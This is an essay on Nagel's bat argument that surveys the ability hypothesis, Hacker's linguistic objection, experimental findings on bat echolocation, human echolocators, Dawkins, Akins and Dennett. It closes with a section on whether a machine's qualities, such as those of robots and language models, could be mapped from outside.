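In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) says that someone who believes in qualia will claim that no lesson can tell people what Vegemite, a yeast-based spread, tastes like, and that tasting it gives them a special kind of information. Lewis thinks a physicalist must reject the claim about information. Information rules out possibilities, so if the taste gave people information that the physical account lacked, some possibilities would be physically the same but differ in another way. He proposes that knowing what an experience is like consists in abilities to recognise it, imagine it, and predict one's own behaviour by imagining it. For example, a person who knows the taste of Vegemite can predict whether she would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

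In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), Lewis lists the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising. He credits the idea to Laurence Nemirow, who proposed it in his 1979 dissertation and whose version depends mainly on imagination. The New Atlantis quotes Nemirow as writing, "I understand the experience of seeing red if I can at will visualize red." It also repeats Lewis's example of a C-38 locomotive, in which someone may recognise its shape on sight without being able to write down a geometrical description, or know the full description without recognising the locomotive.

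Lewis also imagines a device with two parts. One is a data bank, which stores the information it is given and draws inferences from it. The other makes a template of any pattern it is exposed to and uses the template to recognize that pattern later. The device might have a full description of a pattern it has never been exposed to, but no template for it. It would then lack an ability but not any information, and Lewis says that humans might be rather like that.

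On this view, a zoologist with a complete description of the bat would be missing no facts about it. She would still be unable to imagine sonar experience, but Lewis does not find it surprising that lessons cannot give people abilities. However, he says only that there is no reason to think his device *must* be able to make templates from descriptions. A different device might be able to, and a description could then give it the missing ability. What a description can give a listener therefore depends on how the listener's mind works. Humans seem able to gain the ability from a description in easy cases, such as the missing shade of blue. Lewis also allows that artificial means might produce the experience, or traces like those it leaves, in someone who had never had it.

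Jackson replies that Mary gains more than abilities. In his example, she once heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. After seeing a tomato she concludes that she knows more about other people's experiences, then remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising from a single case. Jackson argues that her abilities stay the same while she worries, so she must be worrying about a fact. But a defender of Lewis can say that she is wondering whether her way of imagining red accurately represents other people's experiences. For a physicalist, the answer depends on how similar their brains are to hers, and she already knows how similar they are. Jackson admits that he cannot prove she learns a fact about others.

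### Knowing a shade without being able to find it again

Earl Conee and Michael Tye, among others, object that people can know what a shade is like without having the abilities to recognise and imagine it. Suppose Mary sees a wall painted one exact shade of red. While she looks at it, she knows what seeing that shade is like. The next day she cannot tell it from a shade one just-noticeable difference away, and when she tries to picture it she may picture that neighbouring shade instead. This happens to everyone with most of the shades they see, and it happens with tones too, even to people with absolute pitch.

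Lewis could answer that Mary has less precise abilities, such as recognising the shade as a fairly dark red. But these match only her less precise knowledge. While she is looking at the wall, she seems to know something more exact, and she has no lasting ability that corresponds to it. A reviewer of the essay collection *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge* thinks that knowing what an experience is like after it has ended may well consist in abilities, but that only what Mary knows during the experience could be a problem for physicalists. The ability reply would then account only for knowledge that poses no problem for them.

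Schwarz argues in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not* that Lewis denies only that knowing what an experience is like involves information in Lewis's own sense. Readers often take him to deny that it involves any knowledge that something is the case. If Schwarz is right, Lewis can allow that Mary, looking at the wall, knows that the shade looks like *that*, provided that this rules out no possibility that her physical knowledge had left open. This seems to be his best answer, though it brings him close to the physicalists who say that she has a new concept of an old fact.

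A forum post titled *Phenomenal Knowledge and Abilities* argues against Lewis that a person can imagine red because she knows what seeing it is like, so her knowledge cannot consist in being able to imagine it. Raymont (1999), in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, also defends Jackson. He uses William Molyneux's question to Locke, whether a man born blind who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would know which was which when he first saw them. If he would, he could recognise how a cube looks before he knew what seeing one was like. *The Ability Hypothesis* (2016) defends Lewis and Nemirow against Raymont on empirical grounds.

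The same question arises about a blind woman who has learned the whole colour map and names the red sample correctly when she first gains sight. Lewis could say that she works out the answer by comparing many samples, whereas someone who knows what red is like recognises it at once from a single one. This distinction is reasonable, and it means the map let her identify red without giving her the ability Lewis has in mind.

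The objection about shades matters more for the bat than the other two do. If Mary, while looking at the wall, knows something that no lasting ability captures, a bat may know something similar about an echo while hearing it. Humans would then lack more than the ability to imagine or recognise the bat's experience.

### Hacker's complaint about the words

Hacker thinks all these answers share a mistake, because nothing is left out for them to explain. In *Is there anything it is like to be a bat?* he grants that "What was it like?" is a good question. If someone has been swimming in the sea in January, a friend may ask what it was like, and she may answer that it was wonderful, but not that it was *like* wonderful. Her answer implies that there is something the swim was, namely wonderful, but not that there is something it was *like*. According to Hacker, philosophers got the phrase "there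 is something it is like" from this kind of bad grammar. He adds that most perception calls for no such answer. Seeing a lamp post is usually neither delightful nor dreadful, and there may be nothing more to say.

He also objects to asking what it is like *for a bat* to be a bat. We can ask what it is like for a woman to be a soldier because men are soldiers too and may answer differently. But only a bat can be a bat, so adding "for a bat" excludes no other subject.

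Hacker is right that "there is something it is like" is an odd sentence, and Hoerl cites Paul Snowdon, who questions whether the phrase is useful for discussing consciousness. But Hacker's account of what people ordinarily mean when they ask what an experience is like seems too narrow. If people who ask what seeing red is like want only to know how others feel about it, then Nordby, the vision scientist who saw no colours, had a good answer. He had learned from the history of art what colours have meant to people, but he still thought he did not understand colours. Russell's remark that people know what it is like to see a star does not seem to be about attitudes either.

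The question about the bat can also be asked without the disputed words. Jackson asked what Fred's new colour looks like, which is grammatical, and we can similarly ask how an echo sounds or seems to a bat. Hacker could reply that this question is about the echo and not about a quality in the bat's mind, much as Byrne says that "red" describes only tomatoes. Even so, people who cannot perceive what the bat perceives may be unable to understand the answer.

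If Hacker is right, humans are not ignorant of what it is like to be a bat, because the phrase does not refer to anything they could fail to know. Zoologists can find out what bats detect, and perhaps what they enjoy or fear, by the usual methods. Hacker can accept that zoologists may never know how an echo sounds to a bat, as long as he treats this as a gap in their knowledge of bat perception and not a sign of hidden qualities.

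## What is known of bat echolocation, and whether anything is left over

Zoologists have learned a great deal since 1974 about what bats detect, and they can study this without deciding whether Hacker is right. An experimenter who trains a bat to choose between two echoes is measuring a just-noticeable difference, so the results can be used to build the kind of map that Rosenthal describes. Many experiments use a *virtual target*. A microphone picks up the bat's call, a computer delays or alters it, and a loudspeaker plays it back, so the bat hears an echo from an object that is not there. The experimenter can then change one property of the echo at a time, which a real object would not allow, because an echo from further away is fainter as well as later.

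### Distance

An echo reaches a bat 5.8 milliseconds after its call for each metre between the bat and the object. Grinnell (2026), in *Reflections on the neural processing of echoes for distance information*, credits James Simmons with establishing that bats judge distance by this delay. Simmons, Ferragamo and Sanderson report in *Echo delay versus spectral cues for temporal hyperacuity* (2003) that in most tests the smallest difference in delay a bat can detect is between 40 and 80 microseconds (millionths of a second), equivalent to a difference in distance of about 7 to 14 millimetres. Three bats did less well in *Size Constancy in Bat Biosonar* (2013), where the virtual objects were about two metres away. Their thresholds were 3.2, 3.9 and 5.4 centimetres, on average about 2 per cent of the distance.

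Species differ in how well they judge distance. Grinnell describes a comparison of five European species that hunt near vegetation. Species whose calls swept through a wider band of frequencies could catch prey closer to a wall. Big brown bats can judge distance from calls that sweep downwards, but not from calls that sweep upwards through the same frequencies. No single map would therefore fit every kind of bat.

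The threshold also depends on how the target moves. Baier and Wiegrebe (2018), in *Flutter sensitivity in FM bats. Part I*, trained six pale spear-nosed bats to crawl towards a steady virtual target and avoid one that seemed to swing back and forth. When the target swung twice a second, the bats detected changes in echo delay of less than 100 microseconds either way. At 20 or 50 swings a second they needed changes of 400 to 700 microseconds, equivalent to about 7 to 12 centimetres of distance. At several hundred swings a second they did well again.

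The companion paper, *Flutter sensitivity in FM bats. Part II*, compares this to the way a wagon wheel can seem to stand still in a film. A bat that calls about as often as the target swings hears each echo from nearly the same point in the swing, so successive echoes hardly differ. When the target swings faster, its movement also changes the frequencies in the echo, and the bats may have listened for that instead. If so, the experiment measured two different kinds of just-noticeable difference, and the percentage of correct choices alone would not have shown this.

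### The dispute over ten nanoseconds

A bat moves its head as it listens first to one target and then to another. Simmons and colleagues say these movements make the delay uncertain by about as much as the usual threshold, so that threshold cannot be the limit of the bat's hearing. Simmons had therefore introduced a different test in 1979. One loudspeaker returns echoes that alternate between two delays from one call to the next, and the other returns echoes at a constant delay. The bat earns food by finding the echoes that jitter. Big brown bats can do this when the two delays differ by half a microsecond or less. In the best conditions, with echoes well above the background noise, they detected a difference of about 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). An object moving less than two thousandths of a millimetre would change the delay by that amount.

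Beedholm and Møhl (1998), in *Bat sonar*, argued that the bats had heard a fault in the equipment. Digital devices cannot make such tiny delays, so the experimenters sent the signals through additional delay lines or lengths of cable. If a cable does not match the circuit it feeds, part of the signal bounces back and comes out as a faint extra echo. Beedholm and Møhl found signs in the published calibrations that the echoes differed in more than delay. One figure implied that the signal travelled through the cable faster than light. Simmons attributed this to a printing error, but the corrected figure still gave a speed that was slightly too high. Beedholm and Møhl also pointed out that a bat's breathing and heartbeat move its body by much more than two thousandths of a millimetre.

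Simmons and colleagues replied with an experiment that produced the same total delay from different combinations of digital and cable delay. The bats' choices followed the total delay, whereas a fault in the cables should have made them follow the cable delay. Later measurements of the equipment found no reflections. They also said that the test was never meant to show how accurately a bat locates a moth, and put the bat's ordinary accuracy at about one microsecond.

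This answers the objection about cables well, but it comes from the laboratory that made the original claim. *Jittered echo-delay resolution in bottlenose dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)* points out that the bat studies with thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 microseconds did not test delays below a few hundred nanoseconds, so they neither confirm nor refute the finer figure. *Neural timing of stimulus events with microsecond precision* (2018) says that nobody knows how a bat's nervous system achieves even microsecond precision. Grinnell deliberately leaves the question aside in his review. An engineering paper, *Bat echolocation signals based on the time-varying autoregressive method* (2025), gives 10 nanoseconds as the bat's resolution without mentioning any dispute.

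A map of the bat's qualities depends heavily on which figure is used for the smallest difference in echo delay that a bat can detect. If the steps were equal throughout, one metre of distance would contain about 145 steps of 40 microseconds, 11,600 of half a microsecond, or 580,000 of 10 nanoseconds. Rosenthal would presumably use the smallest difference that a bat can detect in any conditions, since he holds that distinguishable stimuli must produce different qualities. But a bat that detects jitter is comparing one echo with the next, and it might detect that something has changed without either echo seeming nearer.

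Beedholm and Møhl's explanation would not invalidate the JND, because the bats did tell the echoes apart. It would only mean that they did so by some difference other than distance. An experimenter can learn what a bat is distinguishing only if she knows exactly what she has changed in the stimulus.

Different physical changes to an echo can have the same effect on a bat. Simmons and colleagues report that turning an echo's sound wave upside down, so that its peaks become troughs, affects big brown bats like a change in delay of about 15 microseconds. Making an echo one decibel stronger or weaker has an effect of about the same size. Physically different echoes can therefore be hard for a bat to tell apart, much as two lights with different wavelengths can look the same colour to a person.

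### Shape, texture and speed

*Simulated target search by bats using biomimetic SCAT biosonar model* (2026) explains that an insect's head, wings and abdomen each return a small echo. These echoes arrive so close together that they merge into one sound, in which some frequencies are strong and others almost disappear. The pattern depends on how far apart the reflecting parts are in depth. *Biosonar resolving power* (2014) concludes that bats probably rely on the frequencies in the echo to distinguish surface structures less than a millimetre deep.

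Bats are much worse at detecting broad, gentle ripples than closely spaced ones. In *Echo-Imaging Exploits an Environmental High-Pass Filter to Access Spatial Information* (2019), bats had to choose between a flat disc and one with concentric waves. When the waves were about 6 centimetres apart, five of the six bats detected them at a height of 8 millimetres. At a spacing of about 23 centimetres, no bat detected them even at 32 millimetres. A person would probably find the wider waves easy to see.

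Sound also bends round objects in a way that light does not. *Discrimination of object information by bat echolocation deciphered from acoustic simulations* (2024) points out that sound can reach the back of an object, which the eye cannot see from the front. An echo may therefore carry information that sight does not.

JNDs show only which echoes a bat can tell apart, but one experiment also gives evidence about which echoes seem alike to it. In *Object-Oriented Echo Perception and Cortical Representation in Echolocating Bats* (2007), bats learned to distinguish two virtual objects, each made of 12 reflections at random spacings. The experimenters then mixed in versions of the objects scaled to between two thirds and one and a half times their original size. Without being trained to do so, the bats treated most of these as the original object. This is close to the test of similarity that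 Clark took from Quine, though Rosenthal would again object that another task might have grouped the echoes differently.

It is less clear how bats work out shapes in the wild. One idea is that a hovering bat traces an object's edge with its beam of sound, and the echo delay suddenly lengthens when the beam slips off. *Neural Processing of Naturalistic Echolocation Signals in Bats* (2022) says the idea has strong theoretical support but nobody has established whether bats do this. Most recordings of bats' neurons come from anaesthetised animals with their heads held still, so they don't capture neural activity during hovering.

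Horseshoe bats and mustached bats can also detect the *Doppler effect*, the rise in an echo's pitch when the bat and the target approach each other, because most of each call stays at one pitch. A horseshoe bat lowers the pitch of its call as it speeds up, which keeps the echo within the narrow band of frequencies to which its inner ear is most sensitive. A moth's beating wings then stand out as a flutter in the pitch and strength of the echo.

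*Conjugating time and frequency* describes the mustached bat's call, which begins with a steady tone of about 20 milliseconds that gives the target's speed and ends with a sweep of about 3 milliseconds that gives its distance. No single stretch of sound can measure both very precisely, because pitch takes time to measure and delay needs a sharply timed sound. The bats can tell apart tones that differ by only 50 hertz, which for an echo at around 60,000 hertz corresponds to a difference in speed of about 14 centimetres a second. Neurons in a specialised area of the cortex make this discrimination possible. Other neurons in the cortex respond best to a faint part of the bat's own call followed, after a particular delay, by a different part of the echo.

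Humans have no sense that corresponds closely to this one. A person can hear a siren's pitch drop as an ambulance passes, but does not compare that pitch with the pitch of her own call to find out how fast something is moving.

### Sonar together with sight

Bats can also see, and their sight has a much longer range than their sonar. *It's not black or white* (2013) estimates that a bat can detect a forest edge by sonar from at most about 50 metres away, but calculates that it could see an object 5 metres across from 2 kilometres. Bats that hunt at dusk could therefore find their way by eye while using sonar to find insects.

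Stidsholt, Zebele and colleagues (2025), in *Wild bats hunt insects faster under lit conditions*, attached small recorders to 21 wild noctules, a large European species. The bats approached their prey at 7.9 metres a second in the light and at 5.2 in the dark, and in the light they called half as often and more loudly. They evidently used vision, though Stidsholt and colleagues say the light may have helped them see their surroundings rather than the insects. Daubenton's bats kept to their usual pattern of calls when they intercepted targets in the light, according to *Daubenton's bats maintain stereotypical echolocation behaviour and a lombard response* (2024).

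Bats also use memory to guide their movements. In *Spatial priors affect sensory weighting in navigation and landing* (2025), Egyptian fruit bats learned to land on a perch in the light, then repeated the task in the dark. After the experimenters moved the perch 15 centimetres, the bats landed on it in only half of the dark trials and pointed their sonar at its new position in 5 per cent. They apparently relied on where they expected the perch to be. For a description of what sonar is like, it matters whether a bat experiences its echoes separately from what it sees and remembers or has a single experience of a perch over there, and experiments that test one echo at a time cannot settle this.

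### What a map of sonar qualities would still need

Nagel regards such discoveries as examples of the objective phenomenology he had proposed, and they describe sonar much better than his schematic conception of 1974. They supply just-noticeable differences (JNDs) along several scales, including distance, speed and the depth of a surface pattern. They also show that some sonar abilities can be disrupted separately. In experiments on the lesser bulldog bat that Grinnell reviews, artificial calls stopped the bats from judging which of two targets was closer, but the bats could still detect a target and tell whether it was to the left or the right. Judging distance required at least two undisturbed pairs of call and echo, while the other judgements apparently required only one.

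Even so, nobody could combine these results into one quality space. Rosenthal's maps describe a single perceiver at one time, but the figures for speed come from mustached bats, the finest figures for delay come from big brown bats, and the experiments with rippled discs tested spear-nosed bats. Most of the experiments also vary one property and hold the others constant. As with the tones that differed in pitch and loudness, an experimenter may miss the shortest chain between two echoes unless she also tests steps that change two properties at once. Without such tests she cannot say how many dimensions the bat's sonar qualities have or what shape the space is. The trade between loudness and delay suggests that the physical properties will not correspond neatly to the dimensions of the bat's sonar qualities.

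More training and better equipment could fill these gaps. Comparing very different qualities would be harder, because the evidence from scaled objects is only a beginning and bats cannot tell us whether a JND in distance seems as large to them as a JND in texture. Even a complete map of these qualities would not show that bats are conscious of their echoes.

### People who echolocate

Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. *Compression may be a general tendency of auditory distance judgments* (2025) describes an early experiment by Kellogg, who asked people to judge in which of two positions a disc was closer. Blind participants used clicks, finger snaps, hisses and most often their voices. The smallest difference they could detect was between 18 and 30 per cent of the distance. Blindfolded sighted people did not do significantly better than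 chance. But in a later experiment by Schörnich and colleagues, sighted people who trained for 4 to 12 weeks could detect a difference of about 29 per cent. At 1.7 metres this is roughly half a metre, whereas the bats tested at two metres could detect a difference of about four centimetres.

Experts can do much more. *Object recognition via echoes* (2024) reports that they perceive the position, size and orientation of objects and experience *size constancy*, so that an object does not seem to shrink as it moves away, although its echo changes. They also experience the size–weight illusion, in which the larger of two equally heavy objects feels lighter. According to *Effectiveness of time-varying echo information for target geometry identification* (2021), some can identify flat shapes by moving their heads while they click, and they change the number and loudness of their clicks when a target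 is off to one side.

The psychologist Lore Thaler, with Stephen Arnott and Melvyn Goodale, scanned the brains of two blind expert echolocators in 2011. The men listened to recordings of their own clicks and echoes, and to matched recordings without the echoes. The echoes produced extra activity in the part of the brain that handles vision in sighted people, but not in the auditory cortex. This does not by itself show that echoes look like something to these men. The same region also becomes active when many blind people read braille, and nobody takes this to show that braille looks like something to them. One of the men had been blind from infancy, and it is unclear what "looking like something" could mean for him.

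The experts' descriptions vary. Daniel Kish, a blind American who teaches the skill, has compared it to seeing a dark scene by flashes of light, with a sense of three-dimensional space. Other blind people used to report that they felt obstacles as a pressure on the face, which researchers called "facial vision". In the 1940s, psychologists at Cornell University found that people could still detect obstacles with their faces covered but not with their ears plugged, so they had been echolocating without knowing it. In *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*, Allen-Hermanson describes the experiences of expert echolocators as auditory, though admittedly odd, and suggests that they may make bat sonar accessible to human understanding.

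All this undermines Nagel's claim that sonar does not work like any human sense, if the claim is about how the sense operates, because a person who clicks and listens is using sonar. Nagel also claimed that there is no reason to suppose sonar feels like anything humans can experience. There is now some reason to think it does, at least for distance and size, which humans and bats both get from echoes. Someone who knew what Kish experiences could try to imagine a much finer version of it, as Nagel suggested, and this would be extrapolation of the sort Lee describes.

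Human echolocation is only weak evidence of what a bat's experience is like. Expert human echolocators disagree on whether echolocating is more like hearing, sight or touch, so their testimony cannot settle which of these a bat's experience resembles. People who felt obstacles on their faces were wrong about the source of the information, though they may have been right about how it felt. Humans also cannot hear ultrasound, and human echolocation has nothing like the mustached bat's use of pitch to measure speed. Human echolocation may extend what people can imagine, but Nagel still has a good case about the parts of bat sonar that have no human counterpart.

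### Dawkins's coloured echoes

Richard Dawkins suggested in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that sonar may be much like sight. He argues that a sensation depends on the brain's internal model, which natural selection shapes for its task. A swallow and a bat both catch insects on the wing, so they need much the same model, whether the information arrives as light or as sound. On his view, colours are labels the brain uses for differences that matter to the animal. Humans use them for wavelengths of light, and bats might use the same labels for surface textures, so a male bat could look gorgeous to a female because of how his fur returns an echo.

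If Dawkins is right, sonar has no special quality that humans lack. Humans already know red, and would need to learn only that bats use it for, say, furry surfaces. But his own account makes this hard to discover. Any label works if the brain uses it consistently, so a label's function cannot show whether the bat's label for fur is red, blue or a quality no human has experienced. The suggestion is also less plausible because bats can see. A noctule at dusk sees and hears the same insect, and some fruit bats have good colour vision. If texture and colour shared a set of labels, a bat could confuse a furry object with a red one.

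Dawkins gives a reason to think that humans might already have the qualities of a bat's experience. If he is right, someone could imagine that experience correctly without ever being able to confirm it. His suggestion weakens Nagel's premise that sonar feels unlike any human sense, but it does not show that a description can convey those qualities, and Dawkins does not deny that one might leave them out.

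### Akins on the bat's instruments

The philosopher Kathleen Akins thinks Dawkins's picture is wrong from the start. In "What is it like to be boring and myopic?" (1993), which Allen-Hermanson sets out, she argues that what the bat hears is probably "not even what we see, minus little bits and pieces", and may not be an experience of objects at all. Neurons in the bat's auditory cortex register particular facts, such as the target's direction, its distance and the bat's own speed. Akins imagines a tiny pilot inside the bat who reads these facts off dials and works the wings. His decisions would be so simple, she says, that a few fixed rules could replace him, perhaps including one that makes the bat turn sharply upwards when something large looms ahead.

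Akins adds that a hunting bat seems to drop information when it no longer needs it, so that in the last moments it has a very precise measure of distance and little else. She thinks that having a point of view requires conceiving of a world of particular things, and concludes that the bat may not have a point of view. There might then be nothing it is like to use sonar, and nothing for science to leave out. She offers this as a reasonable reading of the evidence and does not claim to have proved it.

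Allen-Hermanson's best reply is that when a moth escapes at the last moment, the bat keeps making its close-range or approach calls, as if it remembered that something was there. If it were following a fixed script, it would go back to searching. He also argues that specialised neurons prove little, since human vision relies on neurons that respond only to edges or orientations, and humans still see whole objects. Akins's case covers only sonar, but bats also recognise landmarks, and some remember which other bats have shared food with them. Even if a sonar response were automatic, it might be conscious, as a sneeze is.

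These points make it very likely that bats have a point of view, and Akins herself mentions several of the abilities that support this. The points are less decisive about sonar. *Place recognition using batlike sonar* (2016) reports that how bats recognise places by echo is largely unknown. A bat might build a three-dimensional model of the place, but other mechanisms are possible, so Akins could still be right that a bat's echoes do not give it a scene.

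Akins's later paper, "A bat without qualities?" (1996), addresses more directly whether anything is left over. Nagel's argument seems to require separating how an experience feels from what it represents, so that science could describe the second and miss the first. Akins asks the reader to picture a messy office and then take away everything the picture represents, including the papers, the shapes and the colours, while keeping the way it looks. She says nobody has any idea how to do this. If people cannot separate the two even in their own experience, they have no basis for saying in advance that a full account of what a bat's sonar represents would leave out how it feels.

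Allen-Hermanson accepts that people cannot have the feel without the content, but replies that one may still be unable to derive the feel from the content. For example, one can perceive the stick's length by sight or by touch, and "she perceives it to be 10 centimetres long" leaves open which experience she is having. Akins could answer that sight and touch also represent much else, such as colour or warmth, and that a complete list of what they represent would settle the matter. That may be so, but someone would have to show it, and a reader who had never been able to see could still ask what the colours on the list were like.

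Both of Akins's papers therefore challenge, in different ways, the claim that something is left over. If the first were right, nothing would be left over because the bat would have no experience, but the evidence about bats does not support this. The second shows only that we cannot assume something must be left over. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats Nagel's conclusion as obvious, but it leaves open whether anything is left over. Akins says much the same of her own results, and calls it disappointing how little insight she gained into the bat's subjective state.

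### Dennett's game

Daniel Dennett, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), maintains that a full study of bats from the outside would tell people what it is like to be one. He proposes a game in which one player describes a creature's experience and the other tries to find something wrong with the description. If the first says that a teddy bear is longing for honey, the second can point out that it has only stuffing inside. If the first says that a bat perceives an eagle with its talons out, the second can ask how far away the eagle is and whether sonar would reveal its talons or feathers. Dennett says that when nobody can find positive grounds for rejecting a description, people should accept it for now as an accurate account of what it is like to be that creature.

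The game shows how much research can contribute. A zoologist can correct the guess that a bat's own shrieks must be painfully loud to it by explaining that a muscle shuts down its ears in time with each one. Dennett also allows for mistakes. His second player objects that sonar reaches only a few metres, but its range at forest edges is estimated at about 50 metres, so some descriptions that failed in 1991 might pass now.

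An opponent will say that the game shows only what bats are *not* conscious of. Much of what a nervous system does is unconscious, so a bat might pass every test and experience nothing. Dennett replies that consciousness is not all or nothing, and that nobody can draw a sharp line between conscious and unconscious states even in people. He also thinks that a bat's mind contains much less than sentimental descriptions suggest, because without language a bat cannot wonder what day it is, or whether it is a bat.

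A more serious problem is that the game can allow two incompatible descriptions. Suppose one player says that near objects seem bright to the bat and far ones dim, and another says the opposite. Each description fits every distance the bat can distinguish, and no experiment on its ears, brain or hunting would seem to favour either. Under Dennett's rule, we should accept both, though at most one can be accurate. He could answer that the two do not really differ, because nothing about the bat would make one true and the other false. Defenders of quality spaces give the same reply about symmetrical maps, and it is open to the same doubts here.

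Dennett's best defence is that people treat one another this way, asking only that a friend's account of her holiday pass ordinary checks. But a listener draws on his own experience of warm sand and cold water to understand his friend. When he hears that a bat senses something small fluttering two metres ahead, he has to draw on human senses too, and the game gives him no way to tell whether he has imagined the bat's experience correctly.

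Dennett also points out, crediting Akins, that someone acquainted with some private quality of bat experience, but ignorant of how the bat's perceptions fit together, would still not know what it is like to be a bat. This holds whether or not there is a remainder. It means that the structure zoologists study is part of what Nagel wanted to know, and that any remainder is only part of the bat's experience. Dennett goes further and says that nothing "interesting or theoretically important" is out of reach. The research on bats cannot establish that by itself, and Dennett bases it on his earlier, general argument that experiences have no intrinsic qualities, which would apply equally to a person looking at a tomato.

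## Whether a machine's qualities could be known from outside

Dennett's general argument would cover any system that has experiences. Few people doubt that bats do, but doubt is more reasonable about an artificial system, such as a robot with a camera or a program that answers questions. Whether such a system has qualities at all is therefore a separate question from what they would be like.

A *machine quality* would be a state that does for an artificial system what a mental quality does for a perceiver. Naming such states does not show that they exist. The replies to Nagel mostly explain how someone could describe a quality that a creature already has, so most of them apply to machines only if machines have such qualities.

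### What could replace kinship

Nagel could assume that bats have experience because they are mammals, but this inference from kinship does not extend to machines. The main alternatives are behaviour, reports, and a theory of what kind of organisation produces experience.

Researchers who study animals often look for behaviour that goes with conscious perception in humans. Rosenthal calls this the marker approach, and objects that it shows nothing unless researchers can also rule out unconscious perception as the cause. Language models, which are programs that learn to continue text, raise a further difficulty. Unlike bats, they learn their behaviour from what conscious people have written, so their output will resemble a conscious being's whether or not they are conscious.

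Language models, unlike animals, can produce sentences that look like reports of experience. Rosenthal relies on sincere reports, but it is hard to tell whether a model's report is sincere. A person's report is sincere when she is trying to say how things seem to her, but a model could produce the same words because people usually write them in that context. Its developers could also train it to affirm or deny having experiences, and its answer would then be evidence only about the training.

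The remaining candidate is a theory such as functionalism, which holds that a system has experiences if its internal states have the right causes and effects, whatever it is made of. Nagel's example of a robot that experiences nothing challenges this view, and functionalists themselves disagree about which causes and effects matter. We can attribute experience to a bat without settling these disputes, because whichever feature of the human brain matters, a bat's brain probably has something like it. But whether a machine has experiences depends on which feature matters.

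### Discrimination tests on a robot

Rosenthal's theory is useful here because a researcher can apply it without first deciding whether the machine is conscious. He thinks qualities can occur unconsciously, so on his view a robot might have them without being conscious of anything, though his paper does not discuss machines.

Suppose a robot sorts fruit using a camera. An experimenter could map the colours it discriminates by finding its just-noticeable differences, as she would with an animal. If the robot had a microphone, she could do the same with tones.

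She would first have to decide what counts as a response. With people, any sign that they have registered a difference is enough. A typical digital camera records red, green and blue on scales from 0 to 255, which gives 256³, or 16,777,216, possible colours for each dot. In a program that follows fixed rules, a change of one step on one scale may alter some number further on. If the experimenter counted every such alteration as a response, there could be a JND at every step. The distance between two colours would then be

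*d* = |difference in red| + |difference in green| + |difference in blue|.

Full red would be 255 + 255 = 510 JNDs from full green, and also 510 from full blue. The three scales can be reordered in six ways and each can be reversed, so 6 × 8 = 48 arrangements, including the original, have exactly the same distances. Because of this symmetry, a colour's place in the map would not determine which colour it was. If the experimenter used only the robot's fruit sorting as evidence, the map would be coarser and probably less symmetrical, because telling red from green is more useful for sorting fruit than telling two blues apart.

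Rosenthal writes that people making perceptual decisions "function somewhat like measuring devices". This comparison creates a problem for applying his theory to machines, because a light meter also responds differently to different lights, and hardly anyone thinks it has mental qualities. Rosenthal could say that qualities belong to perceptual states and that light meters do not perceive. He would then need an account of perception that excludes the light meter and can be used to decide whether the fruit sorter perceives. His argument that processing cannot fully explain unconscious discrimination in people has little force here, because processing alone explains everything the light meter does. If the robot's discriminations depended on qualities, JND tests would show how those qualities were arranged, but the tests would not show that the discriminations depended on qualities.

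Rosenthal's change-blindness test for animals would not settle whether a machine has qualities. An engineer could easily make a robot pass it by giving the robot one process that registers changes and another that controls its answers.

### Distances inside the machine

A researcher who can read a robot's internal states might want to skip the discrimination tests. Most current systems process a stimulus in a series of stages called *layers*, each of which represents it as a list of numbers. She can treat these lists as points in a space and measure the distances between them. But these distances may not match how well the robot tells stimuli apart, so the space is not necessarily its quality space.

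Suppose a layer represents each colour by two numbers, and that the later layers use only the first. Three colours have the representations

X = (1, 0), Y = (1, 9), Z = (2, 0).

X is at a distance of 9 from Y but only 1 from Z. Yet the robot can respond differently to X and Z but not to X and Y, because X and Y have the same first number. A map of internal distances would put X and Y far apart, but a map of discriminations would put them in the same place. Rosenthal would have to prefer the map of discriminations, since a difference that affects none of the robot's responses has no perceptual role.

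Internal distances also depend on arbitrary choices of scale. An engineer could multiply the first number by ten and have the next layer divide it by ten. The robot would behave exactly as before, but X and Z would be 10 apart, further than X and Y. The distances depend on the measure too. Researchers often use cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two points from the origin. By that measure the distance between X and Z is zero, although the robot can tell them apart.

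To work out a system's quality space, a researcher has to find out which of its internal differences affect what it does, and by how much. She can't get this from the internal numbers alone, though they can help her explain why the system discriminates as it does.

### Similarity judgements from language models

Most of the evidence about similarity structure in machines comes from language models. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They described pairs of stimuli in text and asked each model to rate how similar the two were. Colours, for example, appeared as hex codes, which specify colours on computer screens. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair and compared the averages with human data.

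The best correlation was 0.92 for pitch, and the models also did well on loudness and colour. The best results were lower for consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and the timbre of musical instruments (0.42). But when Marjieh and colleagues split their human raters into two halves, the halves correlated at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, so GPT-4 did about as well as could be expected. The researchers had collected the pitch and consonant data themselves, so the models could not have memorised them.

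Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar, and the models' pitch ratings also followed this pattern, with higher ratings for notes exactly 12 semitones apart. Multidimensional scaling arranged the notes in a spiral, with one turn for each octave. GPT-4's training had included images, but its advantage over the other two models was no larger for colour (0.15) than for pitch (0.16) or taste (0.16). Marjieh and colleagues therefore thought the advantage more likely came from richer training on text.

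Correlations can hide large differences between two structures, so Kawakita's group applied its label-free matching method to language models. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* used the same 93 colours as the group's study of people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received hex codes and rated the similarity of every pair five times. The researchers also included two standard formulas for the distance between colours. RGB uses red, green and blue values, and LAB is designed to approximate how different two colours look to people. The table compares the models and formulas with people who have typical colour vision.

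| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation of distances | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |

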